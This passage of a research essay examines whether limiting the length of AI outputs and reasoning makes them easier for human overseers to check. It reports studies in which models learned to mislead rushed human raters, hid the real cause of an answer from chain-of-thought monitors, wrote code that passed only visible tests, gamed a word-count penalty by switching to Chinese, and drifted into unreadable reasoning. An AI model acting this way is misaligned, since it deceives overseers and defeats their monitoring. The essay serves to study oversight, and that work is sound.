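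More reasoning may also do little to improve judgement. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) tests models' "taste" in long research and engineering tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy showed no detectable change between the lowest and highest effort settings (95% interval −3.2 to +2.8 points). But that interval doesn't rule out a small gain, and another model, Luna, improved from 43.8% to 54.5% on the research questions. This is too little evidence to conclude that overseers can shorten reasoning about plans without losing accuracy.

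Limiting the reasoning at each step can also make a long task take more steps. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results on unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules a model has to work out by playing. When only the model's visible notes carried over from one move to the next, it scored 62.7% at maximum effort and cost $26,098. At low effort it scored 17.5% and cost $38,166, and with reasoning switched off it scored 35.2% and cost $49,791. The model probably had to make many more moves when it thought less about each one.

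When the system also kept the model's hidden reasoning between moves, the model scored at least 96.7% at every effort level. It could apparently manage with less new reasoning if it still had its earlier reasoning. But ARC Prize couldn't read that hidden reasoning, so this solution is awkward for an overseer.

### Shorter for the bill or shorter for the reader

Most of this research aims to make models cheaper and faster. Nie and colleagues describe a token limit as a way to control delay and cost, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* says that using fewer output tokens lets customers get more done within their usage limits. The experiments on prompts, cut-offs and rewards measured accuracy and length, not whether people could check the shorter reasoning more easily. Brevity may even make reasoning harder to follow. LeMagIT's *GPT-6.2 Astra et Sol* (2026) reports that the training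 that made the new models more efficient also made their chain of thought less transparent.

The outputs are also too long for human readers. GPT-6 Astra was unusually concise at 27,000 output tokens per task, but that is about 20,000 words, which takes well over an hour to read. A tenfold cut would still leave about eight minutes of reading per task, and would probably make the model much less accurate on hard tasks.

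An overseer who wants something short to read can instead limit only the final argument. Nie and colleagues tested a version of this on MATH-500. They gave the model up to 4,096 tokens for reasoning, and if it ran out, a separate pass used the unfinished reasoning to write the answer under its own token limit. The model got 74.0% right, compared with 71.0% when reasoning and answer shared the 4,096 tokens. The method also tried each problem without long reasoning first, so the separate limit may not explain the whole gain. Requiring a short final argument may still lower accuracy, but the model can reason at greater length before writing it.

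## Whether short explanations help people find errors, and what they cost

A short final argument is worth some loss of accuracy only if people find more of its errors, or find them faster, than they would in a longer one. Researchers began studying this before language models could write long arguments. They used programs that predict outcomes, such as a price or an arrest, from a table of data, and asked how simple a program has to be for people to understand it and notice its mistakes.

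### Models that fit on a page

Some prediction programs are short enough to read in full. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin describes one that predicts whether someone will be arrested again within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. Rudin reports that these rules are about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial program with secret workings that American courts have used.

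Her general claim is that simple models are often about as accurate as complicated ones on well-prepared tables whose columns have a clear meaning, such as age or income. Limiting a model's size therefore loses little accuracy on such data. In a photograph, by contrast, a single pixel means almost nothing, so a page of rules about pixels can't tell a cat from a dog, and large neural networks are far more accurate.

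Small models can be inaccurate on tables too. Suppose a machine breaks down whenever an odd number of its ten switches are on, and every combination is equally common. A decision tree checks one switch at a time. It has to check all ten, because the last switch can always change the result, so it needs 1,024 end points, each giving an answer. A tree that fitted on a page would do little better than guessing, even though the rule can be written in one English sentence. The accuracy lost under a limit therefore depends on the form the explanation has to take, as well as on its length.

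### Proofs that test an explanation

Researchers can also look for a short explanation of a neural network even if the network wasn't designed to be simple. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross and colleagues, 2024) tests such explanations by turning them into proofs that a network reaches at least a certain accuracy. The experiment used small transformers that pick the largest number in a list.

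Suppose the list has four whole numbers from 0 to 63. The simplest proof is to run the network on all 64⁴ lists, about 16.8 million, and count the correct answers. This gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding of the network. Now suppose researchers think the network gives most weight to the largest number and copies it. They can check that it gives more weight to the larger number in each of the 2,016 possible pairs, and that it copies each of the 64 numbers correctly. This takes far less computing, but they have to assume the worst about everything the explanation leaves out. If the network gives only slightly more weight to 41 than to 40, they may have to treat it as failing on every list where 41 is the largest number and 40 also appears.

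A shorter proof tends to give a weaker guarantee, unless the researchers understand the network better. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) summarises the result by saying that faithful explanations lead to both stronger guarantees and more efficient proofs.

The main obstacle was small errors with no pattern that an explanation could describe. If a network makes 100 unexplained errors of size 0.1, some positive and some negative, they will usually partly cancel, leaving a total of about 1. A proof that assumes the worst has to allow for a total of 10. Gross and colleagues suggest that researchers might settle for guarantees about typical cases. They studied only one-layer networks on a toy problem, and the proofs didn't lead to new kinds of insight. "Compact" also refers to how much computing the proof takes, so the method shows whether an explanation is accurate but doesn't test whether people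 can use it to find mistakes.

### New concepts slow readers more than repetition

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, tested what makes an explanation hard to use. They wrote rules for recommending food or medicine to invented aliens, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. Under one rule, an alien that is calm, or that is nodding on a sunny day, should get either spices or vegetables with grains.

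Participants used the rules to make a recommendation, to check one, or to say whether one would still be right if one fact about the alien changed. Lage and colleagues varied the number and length of the rules, how often terms were repeated, and how many new concepts the rules introduced. They measured time, accuracy and how easy people found the explanation. New concepts affected performance more than repeated terms did, and the pattern was similar across the three tasks and for both food and medicine.

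An earlier study by the same group, *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), found that new concepts and extra lines slowed people more than repetition or longer lines did. People worked faster when a rule spelled out a new concept than when the explanation named and defined it separately, which surprised the researchers. For example, if an explanation defines "settled" as "calm or nodding", a reader who meets "settled" in a rule has to remember the definition or go back to it.

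This is a problem for length limits, because they encourage provers to introduce new definitions. Letovsky (2026), in *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, proposes measuring how comprehensible a proof is by its size relative to a shared library of definitions and theorems. Concepts in the library then don't count toward the proof's size, even for readers who have yet to learn them. The trade-off may differ in long arguments, where definitions save much more space, and the 2018 study left open whether its results would hold for much larger problems.

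People may also have a limit on how many concepts they can handle at once. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) cites an experiment by Ramaswamy and others on explanations of what a model recognises in images. The most common preference was for explanations with fewer than 16 concepts, but participants were most accurate with at most eight. Asking readers how much detail they want may therefore lead to explanations that are too complicated for them.

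### Clear models whose mistakes people missed

Understanding a model doesn't necessarily help people notice when it is wrong. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested this in four experiments with a total of 3,800 people, who estimated New York apartment prices with help from a model (*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, 2018).

In the first experiment, some people saw a model that used two facts about each apartment, its size and number of bathrooms, and others saw a model that used eight. Within each group, half saw the formula and half saw only the predicted price. The two models were almost equally accurate on real sales, which fits Rudin's claim about tables. They gave the same predictions for every apartment in the experiment, so any difference in people's answers came from how the researchers presented the model.

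People who saw the two-fact formula were best at guessing what the model would predict, but they didn't follow its good predictions significantly more closely than people who saw the eight-fact model without its formula. The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model's prices for them were much too high. People who saw a formula were less likely to correct those prices than people who didn't see one.

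The later experiments suggest that the formula distracted people from the apartment itself. When people made their own estimate before seeing the model, those who saw a formula became better at correcting its mistakes. When the researchers added a note pointing out that an apartment was unusual, the disadvantage of seeing the formula almost disappeared. In a looser analysis afterwards, people did worst with the full eight-fact formula, which gave them the most to read.

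So people could predict a small model more easily, but they were no better at catching its mistakes. A warning about the unusual apartments helped more, though it made the output slightly longer. Lage and colleagues also cite a 2015 study of software that advises doctors, in which very detailed explanations made users rely on the software too much. Short explanations, or none, prevented this but made users trust the software less.

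### Models that learn to convince people

In those experiments, nothing rewarded the models for hiding their mistakes. But developers often train language models on human approval, which can reward wrong answers that look right. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues tested the effect of this training by giving people three to ten minutes to judge answers to questions about long texts and solutions to programming problems.

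After the training, people accepted the models' answers more often, but the models were no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points on the questions and by 18 on the programs. Some of the programs were harder to read and passed people's simple tests but failed in other cases. Wen and colleagues didn't compare answers of different lengths, but their results show that human approval can be a poor measure of whether an output is easy to check. If developers imposed a length limit and then trained a model on ratings from people with little time, the model could learn to write short answers that look right.

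### Short wrong answers, and better layouts

More recently, researchers have tested how people check language models' explanations. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed 24 people GPT-5's answers to 15 questions from a critical thinking test and asked whether each answer was correct. The answers were 42 to 150 words long. Eight were correct. In the other seven, the researchers left the reasoning unchanged but put a wrong conclusion at the end.

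| Length of the answer | Wrong answers that people rejected | Correct answers that people accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 25% (13% to 42%) | 72% (53% to 85%) |
| Medium | 54% (36% to 71%) | 81% (72% to 88%) |
| Long | 31% (17% to 49%) | 80% (54% to 93%) |

The figures are estimates from a statistical model, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. Participants rejected fewer than half of the short wrong answers, which is worse than chance, possibly because a short answer gives the reader fewer steps to compare with the conclusion. Several participants noticed that the reasoning seemed fine until "a switch at the end".

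This is weak evidence for an ideal length. The intervals overlap, and only seven wrong answers were split among three groups, so a few easy or difficult questions could explain the result. Friedman and colleagues also sorted existing answers by length instead of writing short and long versions of the same answer, so they can't separate the effect of length from other differences between the answers. But the experiment doesn't support the idea that people are most alert when an answer is shortest.

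Layout can matter even when the steps are the same. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, asked 125 people to check ten solutions each to grade-school word problems and to identify the faulty step in any wrong solution. Each person saw one of four layouts:

| Layout | Error detection rate | Average time per solution |
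|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 73.5% | 64.7 seconds |
| Text in separate, colour-coded steps | 80.6% | About 60 seconds |
| Lines of simple code | 82.5% | About 60 seconds |
| Diagram linking each result to the next | 85.6% | 57.9 seconds |

The three new layouts also put a summary of the problem's facts next to the solution. People had more on the screen but finished sooner, probably because they spent less time looking for numbers. The solutions had only four to seven steps, so the layouts might help less with a long argument. The solutions came from a collection in which 450 of 500 were wrong, so readers had good reason to be suspicious. People who check a system that is nearly always right may pay less attention.

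### How much AI-written code people review

Programmers often accept or reject AI-written code without leaving any sign that they examined it. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) covers 33,596 changes that AI agents proposed to popular open-source projects. About 61% had no recorded review, and another 23% had reviews only from AI agents. People reviewed the remaining 5,350, or about 16%. They may have reviewed more than the records show, because maintainers can read a change without commenting on it.

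*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) analysed 278,790 review conversations in 300 projects and found that human reviewers exchanged 11.8% more rounds of comments on AI-written code than on human-written code. Code also grew more in size and complexity when programmers adopted suggestions from AI reviewers than when they adopted suggestions from people. AI reviewers may therefore leave more code for the next person to read.

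*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) compared AI-written code changes with human ones by number of lines, files, commits and other measures, and found significant differences for only three of five agents. A change's written description seems to matter as well as its size. According to *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), an earlier study found that features of the description were associated with how much people engaged with a change and whether they merged it.

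These figures don't show whether people catch more faults in small changes. At Meta, reviews became slower as the average change doubled in length, but reviewers may have been more careful, or the changes may have waited longer in a queue. Large changes also tend to be more difficult. The planted-flaw experiment that Leike recommends could separate the effects of size and difficulty if some reviewers saw the work as one large change and others saw the same work as several small ones. Some faults might be easier to see in the large change, because they appear only when the parts work together.

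### First Proof and its page limits

The First Proof project asks experts to check AI-written proofs of new results. In *First Proof* (February 2026), Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues published ten questions from their own research that they had answered, but they had not yet released the answers. Each question had a human proof of about five pages or less.

They chose that limit because of what AI systems could do at the time, not to help readers. The limit ruled out a lot of important mathematics. Many of the questions weren't significant enough to publish separately, and most came from lemmas in larger works whose main results the systems couldn't yet prove.

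OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes an internal model's attempts at all ten problems and says that their correctness was hard to establish without expert review. The company thought that at least five attempts were probably correct, but experts found an error in another that it had earlier been confident about, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*. In Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, Abouzaid said that "no human who would know what all these words mean" would make some of the mistakes. Referees usually treat fluent technical language as a sign that an author understands the basics, so fluent AI-written proofs can mislead them.

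For the second round, in June, the organisers ran the systems themselves and recruited 30 referees. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) report in *First Proof Second Batch* that the human proofs were at most eight pages long and that the AI systems could use up to 12. At least two referees graded each of the 39 answers. Seven of the ten problems received at least one answer that was correct or needed only minor repairs.

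Referees repeatedly found that, despite the page limit, answers covered routine steps in great detail and hurried through the hardest ones, sometimes by saying that a key claim followed from "standard arguments". One correct answer was so pedantic that referees struggled to follow it, and it included proofs of things that no mathematician would bother to prove. Citations also made short answers harder to check, because a citation takes up only a line but a referee may have to search a whole paper to verify it. A wrong answer to a probability problem relied on two results that it attributed to published papers. Neither result seemed to be in those papers, and the referees found a counterexample to one of them.

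*Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) says that AI-written mathematics often dwells on trivial points while rushing through or even obscuring the most original ones, and that it often lacks an overview to help readers decide whether the argument is worth their time. According to *A software infrastructure proposal for mathematical research with AI agents* (2026), Terence Tao has observed that agents write much longer proofs than people would and rarely reorganise them to make them readable. A page limit would help only if the system met it by cutting the trivial parts.

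In October the organisers raised the limit on human proofs to 12 pages and scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately. The best system, ProofCouncil, solved nine problems, and GPT-6 Astra, working alone, solved seven. Each solved two more than in June, according to First Proof (2026). But a third of ProofCouncil's answers received negative average scores for exposition. This shows that experts can judge an answer correct and still find it badly explained, though it isn't a controlled test of whether better mathematics makes writing worse.

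The October round also gave wrong answers negative scores, so a system could score higher by declining a problem than by answering it incorrectly. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) notes that the evaluation thus accounts for the burden of reading incorrect proofs. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that Anthropic's entry, Siege, declined five problems and solved three of the other five. This left referees only two failed proofs to read from Siege. Humanize, the entry built on an open-weight model, solved none of the ten problems, and every answer it submitted contained major errors that experts had to find.

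## How an output can stay within a limit and still be hard to check

The AI systems in First Proof's second round kept their answers to 12 pages, but they often filled the space with routine steps and hurried through the hard ones. An output can meet a limit in several other ways without becoming easier to check. Sometimes this happens because training rewarded a model for meeting the limit, but it can also happen when nobody is trying to evade it.

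### A one-line program that took 35 years to settle

A Turing machine is a very simple computer that works on an endless tape of cells, each containing 0 or 1. It reads one cell at a time and follows a table of instructions with a row for each of its "states". An instruction gives a symbol to write, a direction to move and the next state. This line describes a complete machine with five states, A to E:

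```
1RB1LC_1RC1RB_1RD0LE_1LA1LD_---0LA
```

The first three characters mean that if the machine reads a 0 in state A, it writes a 1, moves right and switches to state B. The dashes mean that it stops if it reads a 0 in state E. If the tape starts with only zeros, the machine stops after 47,176,870 steps.

In 1962 the mathematician Tibor Radó asked how many steps a machine with a given number of states can take if it eventually stops. The machine that takes the most steps is called the busy beaver. Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found the five-state machine above in 1989, but nobody could prove that it was the busy beaver. Allen Brady, who had settled the four-state case, predicted in 1990 that nobody ever would. An online group, most of whose members had no academic post, proved it in 2024, and *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes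 the proof.

| States | Characters in the description | Most steps before stopping |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13 | 6 |
| 3 | 20 | 21 |
| 4 | 27 | 107 |
| 5 | 34 | 47,176,870 |
| 6 | 41 | Unknown, but more than a tower of 2s whose height is itself a tower of 65,536 2s |

Each extra state adds only seven characters to a machine's description. No program can calculate, for every number of states, the record number of steps a machine can run before stopping. If a program could, it could also tell whether any given machine ever stops, by running it for one step more than the record and checking whether it was still going. No procedure can do this for every machine.

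Most of the difficulty came from machines that never stop, since watching a machine run can't show that it will run for ever. Blanchard and colleagues had to settle 181,385,789 machines. General methods settled all but 13, which needed individual proofs. One of the 13 falls into a repeating pattern only after more than 10^51 steps. Another can be written on one line, but the proof that it never stops takes almost 7,000 lines in Coq.

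Blanchard and colleagues don't expect anyone to work out soon whether certain six-state machines ever stop. One of them, Antihydra, in effect starts from 8 and repeatedly multiplies by one and a half, rounding down: 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60 and so on. It stops if the odd numbers ever outnumber the even ones by more than two to one. By a rough calculation, the chance of this is below one in 10^224,000,000, but that isn't a proof. Another machine, which has 25 states and takes 174 characters to describe, stops only if Goldbach's 1742 conjecture is false. The conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes.

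A length limit on a program therefore does little to limit what the program may do. An overseer could instead stop the program after a million steps, or ask for a proof of what it will do. A length limit also does little to limit the effects of instructions in ordinary language. "Buy more shares whenever the price falls by 1%" is a short rule, but its effects depend on how other traders respond. A limit on spending would be more useful than a limit on the rule's length.

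### Difficulty that moves into definitions and automation

The author of a Lean proof types commands, and Lean turns them into a much more detailed object called a proof term. Lean's kernel checks only the proof term. A one-word command such as "omega", which solves problems about whole numbers, can add a long certificate to it. Aryal found that such certificates make up 32% of the steps in the proof terms of OpenAI's library, compared with 9% in Mathlib. A limit on what the author types would miss nearly all of these certificates. The kernel checks them, but when ordinary writing replaces work with a phrase such as "by standard arguments", nothing checks the missing work.

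Lemmas, the intermediate claims in a proof, can hide even more length. Aryal calculated that some Mathlib proofs would be at least 2^300 times longer without them. A definition can also make a complicated claim look simple. The formula *s* ⊆ *t* has three symbols and no "if", but it means that if something belongs to *s*, then it belongs to *t*. Aryal found an "if … then" condition in 8% of Mathlib's intermediate claims as written, and in 21% after a program replaced the defined terms with their meanings. A complexity limit that counted only the formulas as written would have missed more than half of the claims containing a condition.

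Aryal's program made this mistake at first. Logicians have proved that one unusual kind of proof always contains an intermediate claim with a condition in it. The program found no such claim in more than half of the Mathlib proofs of this kind, partly because it treated formulas like *s* ⊆ *t* as having no condition. Aryal noticed the error only because the results contradicted that theorem. An overseer who measures the complexity of business plans or safety assessments has no such theorem to check the results against.

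Forbidding definitions and lemmas would make some arguments impossibly long. A better rule is to count everything the reader has to check, including any definition that experts haven't already examined. The busy beaver proof would do well under this rule. It has 27,274 lines of Coq and imports about 10,000 more, but the main statement and all the definitions it uses are in a separate file of 121 lines. The file has explanatory comments, and a reader doesn't need to know Coq to follow it. As with any formal statement, somebody still has to confirm that those lines express the intended claim.

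### One large change as many small ones

A limit on the size of each submission can lead people or AI systems to split their work into several submissions. In 2008 Joachim Hertel claimed that a program had settled all but 1,000 of the five-state machines and that proofs by hand had settled 900 of the remaining 1,000. Blanchard and colleagues know of no public copy of the program or the proofs, and they think the 900 proofs would be tedious to check even if they were public. Checking them at ten minutes each would take 150 hours.

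Someone who has checked every piece must also check that the pieces add up to the whole. One missing machine among 181 million would have left the busy beaver result unproved. The online group first relied on a shared list of machines and required a second person to reproduce every program's results independently. The final proof did not need the list, because Coq generates the machines itself and so guarantees that none is missing.

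Software changes that are harmless separately can be harmful together, like the questions Christiano would split among overseers. If one change lets a program read customer files and another lets it send reports over the internet, a reviewer who saw them a week apart could reasonably approve each one. To prevent this, an overseer could require the author to list related changes and explain what they do together. The overseer could also limit the total size of related changes as well as the size of each.

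### What a shorter text leaves out

Shortening a text means guessing what the reader will need. *Towards Efficient Large Language Reasoning Models via Extreme-Ratio Chain-of-Thought Compression* (2026) describes a method in which a language model shortens reasoning by keeping the fewest words that still give a complete path to the answer. The model is instructed to remove filler, dead ends and redundant steps. This suits a customer who wants only the answer, but an overseer may be most interested in the dead ends. For example, if an AI accounting system's reasoning included a plan to hide a loss, which it then rejected, the company using it would probably want to know.

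Companies often provide only a summary of a model's reasoning, which is why Roytburg and colleagues left GPT-5, Claude and Gemini models out of their experiment. A reader who has only the summary can't tell what is missing, so somebody has to compare at least a sample of summaries with the originals.

In interviews for *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), people who looked for errors in models' reasoning complained that it was too long, repetitive and badly organised, and that it jumped abruptly between steps. A length limit would help with the first complaint but could easily make the jumps worse.

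A text can also become denser to fit a limit instead of losing content. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) reports that other researchers have prompted models to condense text, with little loss, into a form that models can still read but people can't. *Thinking Without Words* (2026) trains models to reason in short sequences of invented symbols. After training, a few symbols were very common and most were rare, much like the words of a natural language. A limit of 100 tokens would allow a lot of reasoning in such a language, but people couldn't read any of it.

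Sometimes the problem is how the limit is worded. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, mention an experiment in which researchers penalised models for the number of words in their reasoning, and the models learned to reason in Chinese. This was probably because Chinese has no spaces between words, so a program that counts words by looking for spaces would count very few.

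A model can game a measure in this way without intending to deceive, because training reinforces whatever earns a reward. Deliberate concealment is a separate problem, and OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* gives some reason to think that models are not yet good at it.

### What monitors can detect in shorter reasoning

Lewis-Lim and colleagues tested whether training for brevity makes a model's chain of thought less useful to an overseer. They used three methods to train three open models, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, on competition mathematics. The first method cut off any answer that went over a fixed length. The second used Aggarwal and Welleck's reward for keeping to a requested length. The third rewarded correct answers for being shorter than the model's other attempts at the same problem.

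To measure monitorability, they used a test from *Monitoring Monitorability*, which OpenAI researchers published in December 2025. In the test, a model gets a question with something added that may influence its answer. A second model, the monitor, then reads only the chain of thought and judges whether the addition influenced the answer. The score is 1 if the monitor is always right, and it falls if the monitor misses real influence or raises false alarms.

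In some questions, the addition revealed the user's opinion. Trained models scored at most 0.08 below their original versions, even with reasoning up to 70% shorter. The shortest chains of thought still began by describing the user, with phrases such as "Since Greg is left leaning". A model can admit this kind of influence in one sentence, so even short reasoning had room for it.

In medical questions, the addition suggested a wrong answer. Most of the trained models lost at most about 0.1, but those with a target of 512 tokens lost more than 0.2, and one fell from 0.87 to 0.62. In one question, a 15-year-old developed a high fever and rigid muscles after surgery. The right treatment was dantrolene, but an added sentence said doctors most often chose cyproheptadine. The original model and the brief one both chose cyproheptadine. The original gave the added sentence as its reason, while the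 brief one wrote a medical argument for the drug and didn't mention the sentence.

This kind of omission became much more common in that model. Among answers that went along with the suggestion, the share in which the monitor judged that the model had ignored it rose from 6% before training to 40% after. Another model kept mentioning the suggestion but presented it as confirmation of its own medical reasoning, and the share of such cases rose from 11% to 37%. Those explanations would seem complete to a reader, even though they gave the wrong reason for the answer.

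The number of tokens didn't predict which models became hard to monitor. One model wrote longer chains of thought than another but was harder to monitor, scoring 0.49 against the other's 0.83. How much a model had shortened its usual reasoning was a better predictor, so the same token limit could make one model hard to monitor but not another.

Lewis-Lim and colleagues also measured faithfulness by testing how much the reasoning helped other models predict the model's answer to a similar question. For example, if the predictions are right 60% of the time without the reasoning and 72% with it, the reasoning has removed 12 of the 40 percentage points of error, for a score of 30%. This score fell in 11 of 15 settings, and in one model it fell from 38.4% to about 21%.

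The main cause was that the trained models answered less consistently, not that they explained less. Before training, one model predicted diabetes for every patient with a diabetic glucose level and almost nobody else. After training, it also predicted diabetes for about a quarter of patients with normal glucose. Its explanations still treated glucose as the main risk factor, but had become a poor guide to its answers. This harm isn't inevitable, since in one setting the reasoning became 65% shorter and the score rose slightly.

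Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, got a similar result with a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B. An AI judge rated the model's chains of thought from 0 to 4 on whether a person could understand them and whether they contained all the reasoning behind the answer. On graduate-level science questions, the combined score fell from 3.79 to 3.48 after 200 steps of training for brevity.

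They then trained the model again and rewarded it when its reasoning made its answer easier to predict than its other attempts at the same question did. This recovered 56% of the lost monitorability and kept 80% of the token savings. On competition mathematics, it recovered only 24% of the lost monitorability.

Anwar and colleagues took a coding model whose reasoning rarely mentioned that its programs worked only on the tests it could see. A monitor caught 1.4% of those programs. It caught 37.4% after they trained the model with the new reward, but only 3.9% after training that simply rewarded longer reasoning, although the reasoning was about equally long in both cases.

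Brevity can change a model's behaviour as well as its explanations. *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that shortening reasoning often made models do worse on tests of safety, resistance to making things up, or reliability in different languages. The researchers also trained a version whose reasoning was 19.3% shorter with much smaller drops in performance, so developers can avoid some of this harm if they test for it.

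### Strange wording that doesn't save space

Reasoning models sometimes write in a way that people find odd or can't understand. Sullivan and Koller give a mild example from what users call "Claudish", the style of Anthropic's Claude models: "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land." This means only owners can merge. A more extreme example is the line "Ear illusions." from GPT-5's private reasoning.

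The plain English version of the Claudish sentence is shorter, so compression doesn't seem to explain such language. In the forum discussion *The unintelligibility is ours*, one participant makes the same point about OpenAI's o3, which wrote "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". An efficient code would hardly need to repeat a word. The participant thinks o3's language drifted because nothing in its training encouraged it to keep writing like a person.

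Sullivan and Koller prove that if training rewards only the final answer, the language of a model's reasoning can drift any distance from human language without reducing the reward. Training a model to imitate written examples limits how far it can drift. In their experiments, models drifted more when learning something new than when improving a skill they already had. Models trained separately on the same data also developed different habits, so one model may not be able to read another's reasoning.

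Sullivan and Koller also prove that limiting drift limits the highest reward a model can reach, and suggest that developers can't improve monitorability at the frontier without harming performance. The proof doesn't show this, because their definition of drift covers answers as well as reasoning. A model that always reasoned in perfect English and always gave the right answer would count as having drifted infinitely far from human language, because people sometimes give wrong answers. They acknowledge that the reasoning itself need not change, but argue that if human-looking reasoning leads to answers people wouldn't reach, its meaning must have changed.

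Experiments are better evidence that making reasoning readable can worsen a model's performance. The developers of DeepSeek-R1-Zero found that penalising it for mixing languages made its reasoning easier to read but its answers less accurate. In another experiment that Sullivan and Koller describe, removing the unreadable passages from models' reasoning made their performance considerably worse, so those passages were useful even though people couldn't tell what they did.

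### When a model has to write its reasoning down

One reason for optimism about monitoring is that a transformer needs written steps for long sequences of calculations, so some of its reasoning on hard tasks must appear in the text. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) estimates how long a sequence of calculations can be without written steps.

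They break a model's work into simple operations on at most two numbers and count the longest chain in which each operation needs the result of the one before. Adding four numbers has a depth of two, because a computer can add two pairs at the same time and then add the results. For Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, the depth between one token and the next is at most

11,322 + 20 × log₂ *T*

where *T* is the length of the text in tokens. At the model's maximum length this comes to 11,662. Doubling the text adds only 20, and *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) treats this growth as a minor issue.

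This advantage depends on the design of the model. In a recurrent network, which carries hidden results from each token to the next, the depth of hidden reasoning grows in proportion to the length of the text. A model that passes its internal states forward without turning them into words could do even more of this reasoning. Brown-Cohen and colleagues put no limit on the depth if such a model also has a permanent memory that nobody can read.

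Even an ordinary transformer may be able to do a lot of thinking in 11,662 operations, and the argument doesn't guarantee that people can read what the model writes. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) distinguishes between a model that has to write out its reasoning and one that merely tends to. Following a colleague's suggestion about a drug takes little reasoning, so a model can do it without writing anything. If a limit stops the model from mentioning the suggestion, its answers may be as accurate as before, and a developer who measured only accuracy wouldn't notice the loss.

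A model's written reasoning may not explain its answer. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) reports that even in grade-school mathematics, correct answers often come with invalid reasoning, especially on harder problems. The experiment gave the model no incentive to hide anything or to be brief. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) measured how much each step of a model's reasoning affected the final answer, then tested whether the important steps could be identified from the text. They could be identified reasonably well in wrong answers but hardly at all in correct ones, even though the text was readable.

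### Measuring the reader's success

A better limit would cap the time or skill a reader needs to check an output, whatever its length. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes checking whether a person can read and follow a model's reasoning, and whether that reasoning contains everything the model needed to reach its answer. Reasoning in invented symbols would fail the first check, and a summary that left out the hard step would fail the second.

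Roytburg and colleagues measure a reader's success directly by testing how well weaker models can continue a chain of thought. They point out that "the answer is 5" is very short but isn't reasoning. Because it would still help a weaker model get the right answer, they added a second measure, which is low when all the useful information arrives at once.

Readers may do well on one kind of error and badly on another. A small monitor scored 0.83 out of 1 at detecting errors that Roytburg and colleagues had planted in GPT-OSS-120B's mathematical reasoning, but only 0.47 on the model's own errors. The model's own errors came from problems that most models got wrong, which may explain the lower score. Even so, an overseer who tested readers only with planted errors could greatly overestimate how well they would do in practice.

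The result of such a test also depends on who reads the output. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) describes a security task on which a panel of language models failed, even though the panel had seen the reference answer. Experts or specialised software might have done better. The paper recommends that any claim about monitorability state the kind of monitor, what its performance is compared with, and the kind of failure it is supposed to detect.

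A software company might require that two engineers who didn't write a change be able to find at least 90% of its known faults within an hour. The company would have to test this on a sample of changes, using both planted faults and real ones it discovered later. If it also trained a model to do well on the test, it would need to keep some readers out of the training, because the model might learn to satisfy particular readers without making its work clearer to anyone else. These trials would use some of the reviewing time the limit was meant to save, so the company would probably run them only occasionally and use a simple page or line limit in between.
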